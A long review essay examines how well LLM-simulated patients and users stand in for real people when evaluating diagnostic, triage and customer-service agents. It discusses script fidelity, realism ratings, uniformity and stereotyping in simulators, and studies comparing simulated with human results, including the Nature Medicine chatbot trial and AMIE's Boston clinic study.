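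Most tests of diagnostic agents check only whether a simulated patient's answers agree with the script and sound plausible, and a simulator can do well on both without matching a population of real patients. Suppose a clinic recorded a real woman with carbon monoxide poisoning, and a simulator replayed her answers in every case of that disease. The answers would agree with her record and sound real, but every simulated patient with the disease would report feeling better by mid-morning at work, as she did. An agent that recognized only this pattern would score perfectly on these cases, yet would miss a retired man who is at home all day and whose headache never clears.

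### Replies that match the script

*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) scores script agreement in several parts. "Accurate" means the reply fully answers the doctor's question, and "passive" means it doesn't reveal more than the doctor asked for. "Honest" means the patient denies anything missing from the script. False denials like those in MedRoundsQA raise the "honest" score, so a simulated patient can score better on script agreement while being less like a real one.

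Simulators generally do well on this standard. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja et al., 2026), two clinical educators checked 1,094 replies from patients played by GPT-4o. On average, 96.6% of the replies in a conversation were accurate and appropriate, and 2.8% contained something false or made up. Each conversation had about 52 replies, so a typical one still had one or two of these errors. Newer models also make things up. GPT-5.4-nano, which played the patient in *MoBayes* (2026), was instructed to sound unsure about anything its profile didn't cover, but it sometimes gave a plausible answer of its own.

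Making a simulated patient more realistic can make it less faithful to its script. *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, a 2023 study, compared two sets of instructions for simulated psychiatric patients. When the instructions asked for everyday speech and some resistance to questions, doctors rated the patient's style of expression higher (2.21 versus 1.57), but the patient also seemed to report more symptoms that weren't in its script. Conversely, VeriSim's verifier removed most invented symptoms, and realism ratings fell slightly.

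### What clinicians thought of the conversations

Fang and colleagues asked 30 clinicians to rate the realism of 50 conversations from 1 (completely unrealistic) to 5 (indistinguishable from real patients), without telling them where each came from. In 35 of the conversations, a clinician talked to one of KlinikeBench's simulated patients. The other 15 came from MTS-Dialog, an existing collection of doctor–patient dialogues.

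| Quality | KlinikeBench's simulated patients | MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the history gradually | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| Shows appropriate emotions | 3.50 | 3.31 |
| Seems human | 3.76 | 3.45 |

The simulated patients seemed more human to the clinicians than the patients in MTS-Dialog did, but it isn't clear that the MTS-Dialog conversations came from real patients. Fang and colleagues call the collection real in one place and realistic in another, and say that it draws on patient records. A record usually contains a doctor's summary, not a transcript, so somebody probably wrote the dialogue from the notes. If so, the clinicians were comparing two kinds of artificial conversation.

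If the MTS-Dialog conversations were real after all, the ratings would be even harder to interpret, because clinicians would have given real patients only 3.45 on a scale where 5 means indistinguishable from real ones. The differences are also small, at most about a third of a point. With only 15 reference conversations, a few stilted ones could account for much of the gap. Clinicians did rate KlinikeBench's patients as fairly believable.

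Chen and colleagues also checked their simulator by having two senior physicians review randomly chosen encounters from GPAGENTBENCH-2K. The physicians judged whether the patient model's answers were consistent with the case script, whether they were clinically realistic, and whether the model kept to the persona it was told to play. The paper reports high performance on all three and strong agreement between the physicians. This review can't show whether the benchmark has too many anxious patients, or whether they are all anxious in the same way.

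### Simulated patients and doctors playing patients

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues also tested whether people could tell a simulated patient from a human one. The human dialogues came from practice interviews in which senior medical students questioned resident doctors in Canada who were playing patients. GPT-4o answered the same questions from a script based on each interview. Fifty psychology undergraduates then judged 20 dialogues, ten of each kind.

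Half of the students got a short written hint that a computer's replies tend to be more formal, avoid fillers such as "um", repeat fewer words and are sometimes longer.

| Correctly identified | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-4o dialogues | 32% | 52% |
| All dialogues | 55% | 68% |

Without the hint, students recognised only a third of the GPT-4o dialogues, fewer than they would have by tossing a coin. They called about 73% of all the dialogues human, so they were bound to miss many of the artificial ones, and the low score doesn't mean that GPT-4o seemed more human than the residents.

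A few sentences of advice on what to look for raised the students' overall accuracy by 13 points. A simulator that passes a test like this has fooled one group of raters, and better-informed raters might still detect it.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave ten models the doctor's side of 21 respiratory interviews from the same collection and compared their replies with those of the people playing the patients. The people averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, with 11.8 and 13.2, but Llama-3.3-70B averaged 38.9 and Mixtral 89.7.

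The human replies also averaged 1.12 interjections, such as fillers and hesitations, and every model used fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.89 per reply, but its replies were almost three times as long, so it used about 2.5 interjections per 100 words, compared with about 8.7 for the humans.

All ten models also stayed closer to the question than the humans did, as measured by how similar in meaning each reply was to the question before it. In a diagnostic interview, a patient who wanders off the question can waste a turn or mention a clue that the doctor hadn't thought to ask about. No model was closest to the humans on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was among the best at reproducing what the humans had said but was wordier.

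The human "patients" in both studies were doctors, who know how doctors like to hear a history. They probably gave tidier answers than real patients would, so these comparisons may understate how much the models differ from real patients.

### Real conversations with health chatbots

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and in the emotions they expressed. These conversations are a better reference for testing a health chatbot than interviews with a doctor, because people may type to software differently from how they speak in a clinic.

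The researchers then built a simulator that separately models the clinical content and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Most personas mix these. PatientSim's overanxious patients, for example, are also talkative about their symptoms. If the settings were separate, a tester could make the teacher with the headaches frightened but brief, or calm but talkative, and find out which trait helped the agent.

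To test plausibility, Matos and colleagues asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and they were right 55% of the time. If half of the conversations were real, guessing would give 50%, and a grader would get 55% by recognising one conversation in ten and guessing the rest (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50). This is stronger evidence than the comparisons with actors because the real conversations came from patients, although graders given a good hint might have done better here too.

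Matos and colleagues then tested four language models on 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency, using five personas. They found that communication style can significantly change the triage outcome, much as it changed diagnostic accuracy in VeriSim. They warn that systems built for idealised patients may do worse with real ones and widen health disparities. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which Bean and colleagues found that real users also leave out information.

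The 55% still only measures plausibility. A grader judging conversations one by one wouldn't notice if the simulated patients all hesitated in the same places. Five personas alone also can't reproduce the range of behaviour in 2,053 conversations.

*SIM-UT* (2026) addresses the same problem with local knowledge. It tests triage chatbots, including a hearing-health service in South Africa and a respiratory screening programme in India. The people who run each chatbot compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they thought the simulated conversations were representative, though this judgement rested on their impression. The resulting patients for India wrote in Hindi, Punjabi, a mix of Hindi and English, or Hindi in Roman letters with some Marathi words. A designer working only from medical literature could easily have missed the last of these.

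### Two patients with the same total score

The most direct test of whether simulated patients match a real population comes from psychiatry, where *The Average Patient* (2026) compares them with real people on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and other symptoms. The simulated patients mostly fill in forms instead of answering a diagnostic agent's questions, so the results are indirect evidence about diagnostic interviews.

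The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The researchers had answers from 41,714 adults in a US health survey. They gave 17 language models a one-line persona that stated how severe the patient's depression was, and had each model fill in the form many times.

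They then compared each model only with real people who had the same total score, so that any difference would be in which symptoms made up the total, rather than in how depressed the simulated patients were overall. The table shows four invented people who all score 15.

| Symptom | Real person A | Real person B | Simulated patient A | Simulated patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
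| Low mood | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor sleep | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Changed appetite | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling worthless | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor concentration | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers measure variety by adding up the differences between two people's answers. In the table, the two real people differ by 18 points and the two simulated people by 4, so the real pair's answers are 4.5 times as varied.

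The actual results are similar. Among answer sheets with totals from 15 to 24, two from real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two from the same model. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while roughly half of real people with the same totals did. Across all the questionnaires and groups of people, real answers were 1.5 to 11 times as varied as the models' answers. One group was older adults in China starting treatment in a depression trial, so the pattern isn't limited to comparisons with the general public.

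The proposed explanation is that a model gives each symptom the level typical of the stated condition and severity. A clinician might find the patient plausible because each answer is reasonable, but hardly any real patient is typical in every respect.

The researchers also derive a limit on how much simulated patients can vary:

*H*(answers) ≤ *H*(persona) + Σ *H*(each answer | persona)

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Under the formula, simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model's individual answers are random. A persona that specifies one of four severities adds at most 2 bits.

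The models' answers added little randomness, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits each, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. At the models' highest figure, 0.73 bits, nine answers give about 6.6 bits, equivalent to roughly 97 equally likely answer sheets for each severity. At the lowest figure for real people, 1.15 bits, nine answers are equivalent to about 1,300 answer sheets.

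Uninjured people imitated injured patients better than the models did. In a separate study, researchers had told 39 uninjured students to fake the psychological effects of an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, compared with at most 37% as often for the models playing injured students. This is one small study, but it suggests that human actors may give a more natural mix of present and absent symptoms than a language model does.

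Giving the models a biography, telling them that people differ, or using larger models didn't make their answers as varied as real people's. Showing them five real answer sheets as examples helped more, but on average they still produced only about half of the real variety. In simulated interviews, the best approach was to give each patient a real person's full set of answers and let the model choose only the wording. This restored half to two-thirds of the variety in those answers.

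### The same agent with half the accuracy

The uniform patients also distorted the score of an AI system that assessed them. The researchers built a simple agent that interviewed each patient about all nine symptoms and estimated the PHQ-9 score from the transcript. They told some patients only how severe their depression was and gave others a real person's answers.

The agent put 42% to 61% of the patients given real answers in the right severity band, depending on the patient model, compared with 20% to 26% of the patients given only their severity.

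Most of this drop came from using the assigned severity labels as the answer key, because the simulated patients tended to answer as if they were more depressed than their labels. Models told to be mildly depressed, for example, typically scored 12 on the questionnaire, although the mild band ends at 9. In the interviews, the agent rated patients with mild to moderately severe labels above their band at least 99% of the time. It couldn't rate the severe patients too high, because there is no higher band. If the four severities were equally common, getting only the severe patients right would give a score of 25%, about what the agent got.

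Human raters had the same difficulty. In a sample of transcripts, five graduate students chose the right severity band for 35% of the patients given a stated severity, compared with 56% of those given real answers. The models may have exaggerated the symptoms or interpreted "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10. In either case, the agent lost marks for judging severity by how ill the patient sounded.

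Simulated patients given only a severity level also couldn't test whether the agent recognised absent symptoms. They had nearly every symptom, so an agent that always answered "present" would have done as well as one that used their replies. Among patients given real answers, 18.8% of the first eight symptoms were absent. The agent got 96% to 98% of these patients' symptoms right, while always answering "present" would have got 81%.

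Simulated patients in diagnostic tests usually have scripts much more detailed than a one-line description of severity, so the same problem should be smaller. KlinikeBench's scripts, for example, list both present and absent symptoms. The risk is greatest where the script doesn't cover a detail. When Kyung and colleagues let PatientSim's patient model fill gaps in the record, clinicians found the additions highly plausible. But an addition can be plausible because it is what an average patient would say. If every patient with pneumonia gets the same typical details, the cases will be more alike than real ones, and probably easier to diagnose.

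### Patients who feel better too soon

Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, compare whole conversations with simulated and human patients. Their subject is also depression, in simulators meant for training counsellors. They built patient profiles from existing conversations, had simulators play those profiles with a language model as the counsellor, and compared the results at three levels:

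- For single turns, they count the words in each message and sentence.
- For whole dialogues, they measure how varied the patient's vocabulary is and how often signs of depressed speech appear, such as hesitations and words like "always" and "never".
- For the population, they compare the spread of vocabulary scores across patients and track how the mix of messages changes as conversations go on.

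A language model labels each message by whether the patient is stuck on the problem, starting to reflect on it or showing real change, with a separate label for filler. For each of the first 16 turns, Hoang and colleagues compare the shares of these labels in the simulated and human groups using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. They then average the results over the turns. A simulator whose patients are believable at every turn can still score badly if they all change at the same time.

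The simulated patients tended to change together. More than 40% of the human patients were still stuck on the problem throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated ones began leaving that stage quickly around the third turn. The simulated patients' mood also went from negative to positive faster and more uniformly than the human patients' did. They wrote longer messages with a more varied vocabulary, but differed less from one another.

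Hoang and colleagues tested seven language models in two simulation frameworks, which are different ways of writing the patient's instructions and checking its replies. The framework could matter more than model size, and some small models were closer to the human conversations than larger ones. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a newer, larger patient model will be more realistic.

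Twenty mental health professionals also compared the simulators, and their preferences agreed closely with PSI-Bench's ranking (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This makes it less likely that the counts measure something trivial. Hoang and colleagues wanted such counts partly because researchers often use language models as raters instead, and in an earlier study a model's fidelity scores had moved in the opposite direction to experts' ratings.

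PSI-Bench's human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted because real therapy sessions are private, so it can't yet show that simulated patients match real patients with depression. Its approach would also suit diagnostic tests. For instance, researchers could count how many symptoms simulated patients had mentioned by each turn and compare the counts with those from recorded consultations.

### Stereotyped patients

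Simulated patients can also exaggerate differences between groups while leaving out the variety within them. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit of simulated patients for medical students, in which the patients were being assessed for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations and ran 20 conversations with fixed questions for each combination, 4,320 in total.

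Anal sex appeared in all the cases of gay men, 83% of those of bisexual men and 3% of those of heterosexual men. The six demographic factors together explained 32% of the variation in overall sexual risk. The simulator therefore tied behaviour closely to identity. Yesil writes that the AI exaggerated clinical reality, but his summary gives no matching figures for real patients, so readers cannot tell by how much.

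An agent could do well with such patients by inferring risk from a man's sexual orientation instead of asking about his sexual behavior. It would then probably miss a heterosexual man who needed PrEP. Each simulated patient could still answer consistently with his script and seem believable.

A language model that writes the case can introduce stereotypes before the conversation starts. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Sorich, 2026) examined 36,000 clinical vignettes written by two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the vignettes often repeated racial and gender stereotypes about disease. Using real records or clinicians' own cases reduces this risk, but the patient model can still add stereotypes when it improvises.

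Simulators may also be least accurate for the groups that most need testing. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* tests how well four models predict what patients understand of the written summary they get on leaving hospital, which is a reading task rather than a diagnostic conversation. The models were least reliable for groups whose members gave varied answers, and they tended to reproduce the understanding of men, highly educated people and people who seldom used health care. A chatbot tested on such simulated patients could therefore seem clear in testing but confuse many real users.

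In the PrEP audit, the written case and the live role-play sometimes had opposite biases. According to Yesil, the model gave women higher alcohol use when it wrote their scripts, then portrayed them as drinking less when it played them. The two errors cancelled out in the finished conversations, so an auditor who read only those would have missed both. If a clinician had replaced the scripts with accurate ones, the simulated women would have been portrayed as drinking too little.

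## Whether results with simulated patients predict results with people

To find out how well scores with simulated patients predict scores with people, researchers have to test the same AI system on the same cases with both groups and compare the results.

Scores with simulated patients can predict some aspects of results with people but not others. If every agent scored ten points higher with simulated patients than with people, the scores would be too high but would still rank the agents correctly. An agent's average score could also be accurate even if its scores on individual cases were wrong, because errors on hard cases can cancel opposite errors on easy ones.

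### Ten scenarios with people and with GPT-4o

The main medical evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

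Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed possible diagnoses for each scenario, and any condition on any of their lists counted as relevant. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each included some irrelevant details, as a real patient's history would.

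The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the chatbot part with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it a scenario and the same two questions, and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms and keep its messages fairly short. It chatted with one of the three models and then answered the questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

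| | Models given the full scenario | Simulated users with a chatbot | People with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated users scored at least 26 points higher than the people at identifying conditions and at least 13 points higher at choosing the level of care. On the level of care, they did about as well as the models alone, as if there were no communication problem.

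People with a chatbot were no better at choosing the level of care than people without one. They were also worse at naming relevant conditions, as the group without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of naming one.

### Ten simulated users with one answer

The simulated users also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users or none of them got the level of care right. This is probably because ten runs of one model with one set of instructions are more like one person answering ten times than like ten different people. *The Average Patient* found the same lack of variety in questionnaire answers.

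It also means that the 300 conversations provide less information than 300 independent ones would. Bean and colleagues give the 57.3% a margin of 5.6 points either way, which is correct for 300 independent answers. If the ten runs of each combination nearly always agree, they provide little more information than a single run, and 30 answers would give a margin of about 18 points. Running each scenario a hundred times would hardly narrow that margin, but adding scenarios would, and using more varied patients might.

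To test whether the same scenarios were hard for both kinds of user, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

people's score = *a* + *b* × simulated users' score

Each of the ten scenarios is one point on the graph. If the slope *b* is 1, then when simulated users score ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also score ten points higher on it. If *b* is 0, the simulated score gives no information about which scenarios people will find hard.

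| Chatbot | Slope for level of care | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for the level of care are low partly because the simulated scores are so extreme. When nearly every simulated score is 0% or 100%, the slope is roughly the gap between people's average scores on the scenarios that simulated users always got right and those they always got wrong. A slope of 0.33 could therefore come from people scoring 60% on the first group and 27% on the second. The simulator would then have separated easier scenarios from harder ones well, but exaggerated the difference. So the simulated scores probably contained some information about which decisions people would find difficult, at least with GPT-4o, the only chatbot for which the slope's margin of error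 clearly excludes zero.

For naming conditions, the simulated scores did not predict the results with people at all. Each simulated score comes from only ten conversations, and the resulting randomness pulls the slope towards zero, but it is unlikely to have pulled a slope down from near 1. Even at the top of its margin of error, the slope is 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.12 for Llama 3 and 0.50 for Command R+.

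Written exam questions predicted people's results no better. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models' accuracy on them was largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

### Telling the model and using its advice

Users affect the result through what they tell the model and what they do with its advice. Suppose the teacher with the headaches types that she has had them for three weeks and asks whether it could be stress. She hasn't said that the headaches go away at work, so the model may never suggest carbon monoxide. Even if she does say so, and the model suggests migraine, tension headaches or carbon monoxide, she might decide it's migraine and book a routine appointment.

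Bean and colleagues separated these two steps by checking whether the model had named a relevant condition at any point in its conversation with a person.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one while talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The share of responses that included a relevant condition fell by 18 to 32 percentage points before the user had any advice to follow. It fell by at least another 31 points afterwards, to less than 34.5% of people's final answers.

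Missing information explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16, the person's opening message left out something the model needed, and in nine of those the person never added anything. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and a model that answers only that question won't list other conditions. When the models worked alone, the researchers asked them directly for relevant conditions.

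The models made mistakes too. Two people described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

The second loss occurred largely because people were poor at picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

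A benchmark's diagnostic accuracy depends only on what the agent concludes. In AgentClinic, the patient model also rates the doctor afterwards, but those ratings don't affect the accuracy score. Such a benchmark should therefore be compared with the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model named a relevant condition, not with the much lower share of correct final answers. But an agent meant to advise the public directly also has to get through the second step, which a diagnostic score doesn't measure.

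This also limits what the slopes can show about diagnostic benchmarks. Bean and colleagues compared the final answers of simulated and human users, which depend on both how users describe their symptoms and how they use the advice. A simulator could describe symptoms just as people do and still get a slope of zero if it used the advice differently. GPT-4o is probably better than most people at picking the right disease from a list, even when told it has no medical knowledge.

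Of the three models, Llama 3 did best and Command R+ did worst when given the full scenario, but Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversations with people. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. If it is real, someone choosing a chatbot by its answers to complete scenarios would not have picked the one that did best with people.

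### Would newer models or better simulators change this?

The participants were acting out a written scenario that gave them an accurate account of their symptoms, which someone with real chest pain would have to put together alone. But a sick person has more reason to read the chatbot's advice carefully than a participant paid £2.25, and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. It isn't clear which of these matters more. These differences matter less for the comparison with simulated users, because GPT-4o worked from the same scenarios.

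The simulator was also simple. It had no persona, memory problems or mistaken beliefs, and every simulated user had identical instructions. Patients like PatientSim's or VeriSim's would probably have given more varied answers, but predictive validity depends on whether they would have had difficulty with the same scenarios as people. The comparison was exploratory because the team added the simulated conversations after registering its plan for the human study. Each slope was also based on only ten scenarios, so one or two unusual cases could change it substantially.

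People used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. A newer model might ask for the missing symptom instead of answering the question about stress. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Later work hasn't settled whether results with simulated patients predict results with people. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assess the chatbots' communication skills in 12 of the original 1,800 conversations, so the paper adds no new models or participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, but nobody conversed with it. A replication would need new participants, current models and at least one simulator more elaborate than the original, all tested on the same scenarios.

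Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that training can improve a simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on maths tutoring or writing a document, then rated it. The trained simulators read each conversation and gave a rating after every turn. At every model size, their average ratings agreed better with the people's than did those of simulators given only written instructions. But these simulators rated conversations that people had already held, whereas a simulated patient has to produce its side of the conversation. A simulator that rates conversations well could still be too helpful when it plays a patient.

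### Customer service, with more simulators and more tasks

Two studies of customer service compare simulated users with people on a larger set of tasks. They aren't clinical evidence. A customer who wants to change a flight knows what the problem is, while a patient usually doesn't. But the tests work much like diagnostic ones. Both studies use τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests to a shop or an airline and a program grades the result, mainly by checking whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

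Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did. People wrote shorter messages, were less polite and gave fewer details at once. About 29% of people's turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

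The agent scored lower with four simulators specially trained to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task's instructions. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A lower score with a simulator therefore doesn't prove that the simulator is more realistic.

Both studies also measure how far the success rates differ at each level of difficulty:

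*E* = Σ (share of tasks at this level) × |success with simulated users − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent succeeds in 90% of them with simulated users and 80% with people. In the other half, it succeeds in 30% with simulated users and 40% with people. Both averages are 60%, but *E* is 10 points because the opposite errors do not cancel in it.

When Zhou and colleagues compared one group of people with another in this way, *E* was 8.1 points, so no simulator could be expected to do much better. GPT-4o came close, at 9.6 points, while the newer GPT-5.1 was at 17.2. But GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human, scoring 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's. Qwen3-235B had the best style score, 60.8, but its *E* was 11.7 points.

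The gap between GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B in *E* is within the margins of error, so it doesn't show that stilted simulators predict better. But it does suggest that Zhou and colleagues' measure of style, like the realism ratings that clinicians give simulated patients, is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes. The team also tried to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike by rewriting its instructions to include the human habits they had observed. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but *E* worsened from 18 to 29 points.

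### Errors in both directions

In the other study, simulated users made some tasks too easy for the agent and others too hard. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had measured each task's difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and chosen three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

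The agent's average success rate over these tasks was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States. These averages are close, but *E* was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks would have appeared even if the researchers had rerun the same simulator instead of testing with people. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5 = 0.33). Some tasks the agent can sometimes complete will therefore land in the bottom group by chance, and it would probably have succeeded at a few of them in a rerun. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% on the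 full set of shopping tasks, so a rerun would more likely have raised the score. However, there were only three tasks at the 60% level.

The simulated users also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. *E* was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Everyone worked on the same set of tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. Among people aged 18 to 34, the match was equally poor for speakers of African American Vernacular English and participants in India, with an *E* of 18.9 points for each group, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

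If the same thing happens in medicine, an agent's score would be least reliable for patients who speak least like the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues think longer conversations, such as those in healthcare, might make these differences larger, but they haven't tested this. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to clinical conversations.

The choice of simulator also affected the score. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

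The causes of failure also differed between conversations with simulated users and those with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations from each group. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. People caused most of their own failures, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A team that studied only the simulated failures would spend its time correcting the agent's actions and might never work on helping confused customers.

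Most benchmarks are meant to find the best of several agents, but neither study shows whether simulated users would pick the same one as people would. Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent. Zhou and colleagues added a second, but used it to check their ranking of simulators. If simulated users raised every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but the increase may well differ between agents. Suppose agent A scores 75% with simulated users and 60% with people, while agent B scores 70% and 65%. B is better at handling vague or incomplete requests, but that skill doesn't help with simulated users who explain everything, so A comes first.

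### AMIE with 98 patients in Boston

Google's AMIE has talked with simulated patients, actors and real patients. In the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, patients had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE from home while a physician watched on a shared screen. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor they were due to see. That doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

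Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 cases (56%), among its first three suggestions in 73 (75%) and among its first seven in 88 (90%). With 98 patients, the 56% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That figure is the most comparable to an AgentClinic score, because AgentClinic accepts only one diagnosis.

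The study shows that AMIE can take a useful history from people with real symptoms, including some who typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. In Bean and colleagues' study, people had to decide what to tell the chatbot, and they left some information out. AMIE leads the interview, which may draw out some of this kind of information. However, its list of suggestions was often accurate from the first exchange, so in many cases the accuracy may have come largely from the patient's opening complaint.

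The study can't show whether AMIE's earlier results predicted its results in the clinic. The earlier studies used other cases and older versions of AMIE, so a difference in accuracy could come from the patients, the diseases or the model. Even during the clinic study, Google switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies were taking too long.

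Every patient used AMIE, so there was no control group. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to one of three groups before they saw a specialist. One group used a chatbot called PreA alone, one used it with help from staff, and one didn't use it. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. This design can show whether a chatbot improves care, but not whether simulated patients give accurate scores. To test that, AMIE would have to interview simulated versions of its 98 real patients.

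Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors. Eight physicians rated both without knowing which were which, after the researchers cut each patient's two lists of diagnoses to the same length. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans for treatment and tests, but the physicians rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

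AMIE was more accurate than the doctors in the earlier study with actors, but it lost that lead with real patients. The doctors' situation had also changed. They could only type to the actors, but in the clinic they could talk to patients, examine them and read their medical records, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the chat. Its earlier lead may have been partly due to the restrictions on the doctors, so the loss of that lead is weak evidence about how well actors stand in for real patients.

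AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of a doctor who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. In 57% of the 44 survey responses from doctors who had reviewed AMIE's output, the doctor said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and the patient recovered without tests, the suggestion would count as correct whether or not it was. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in the cases without a confirming test, as would be expected if this had happened, but the difference wasn't significant. Simulated patients at least avoid this problem, because their diagnosis is fixed before the agent says anything.

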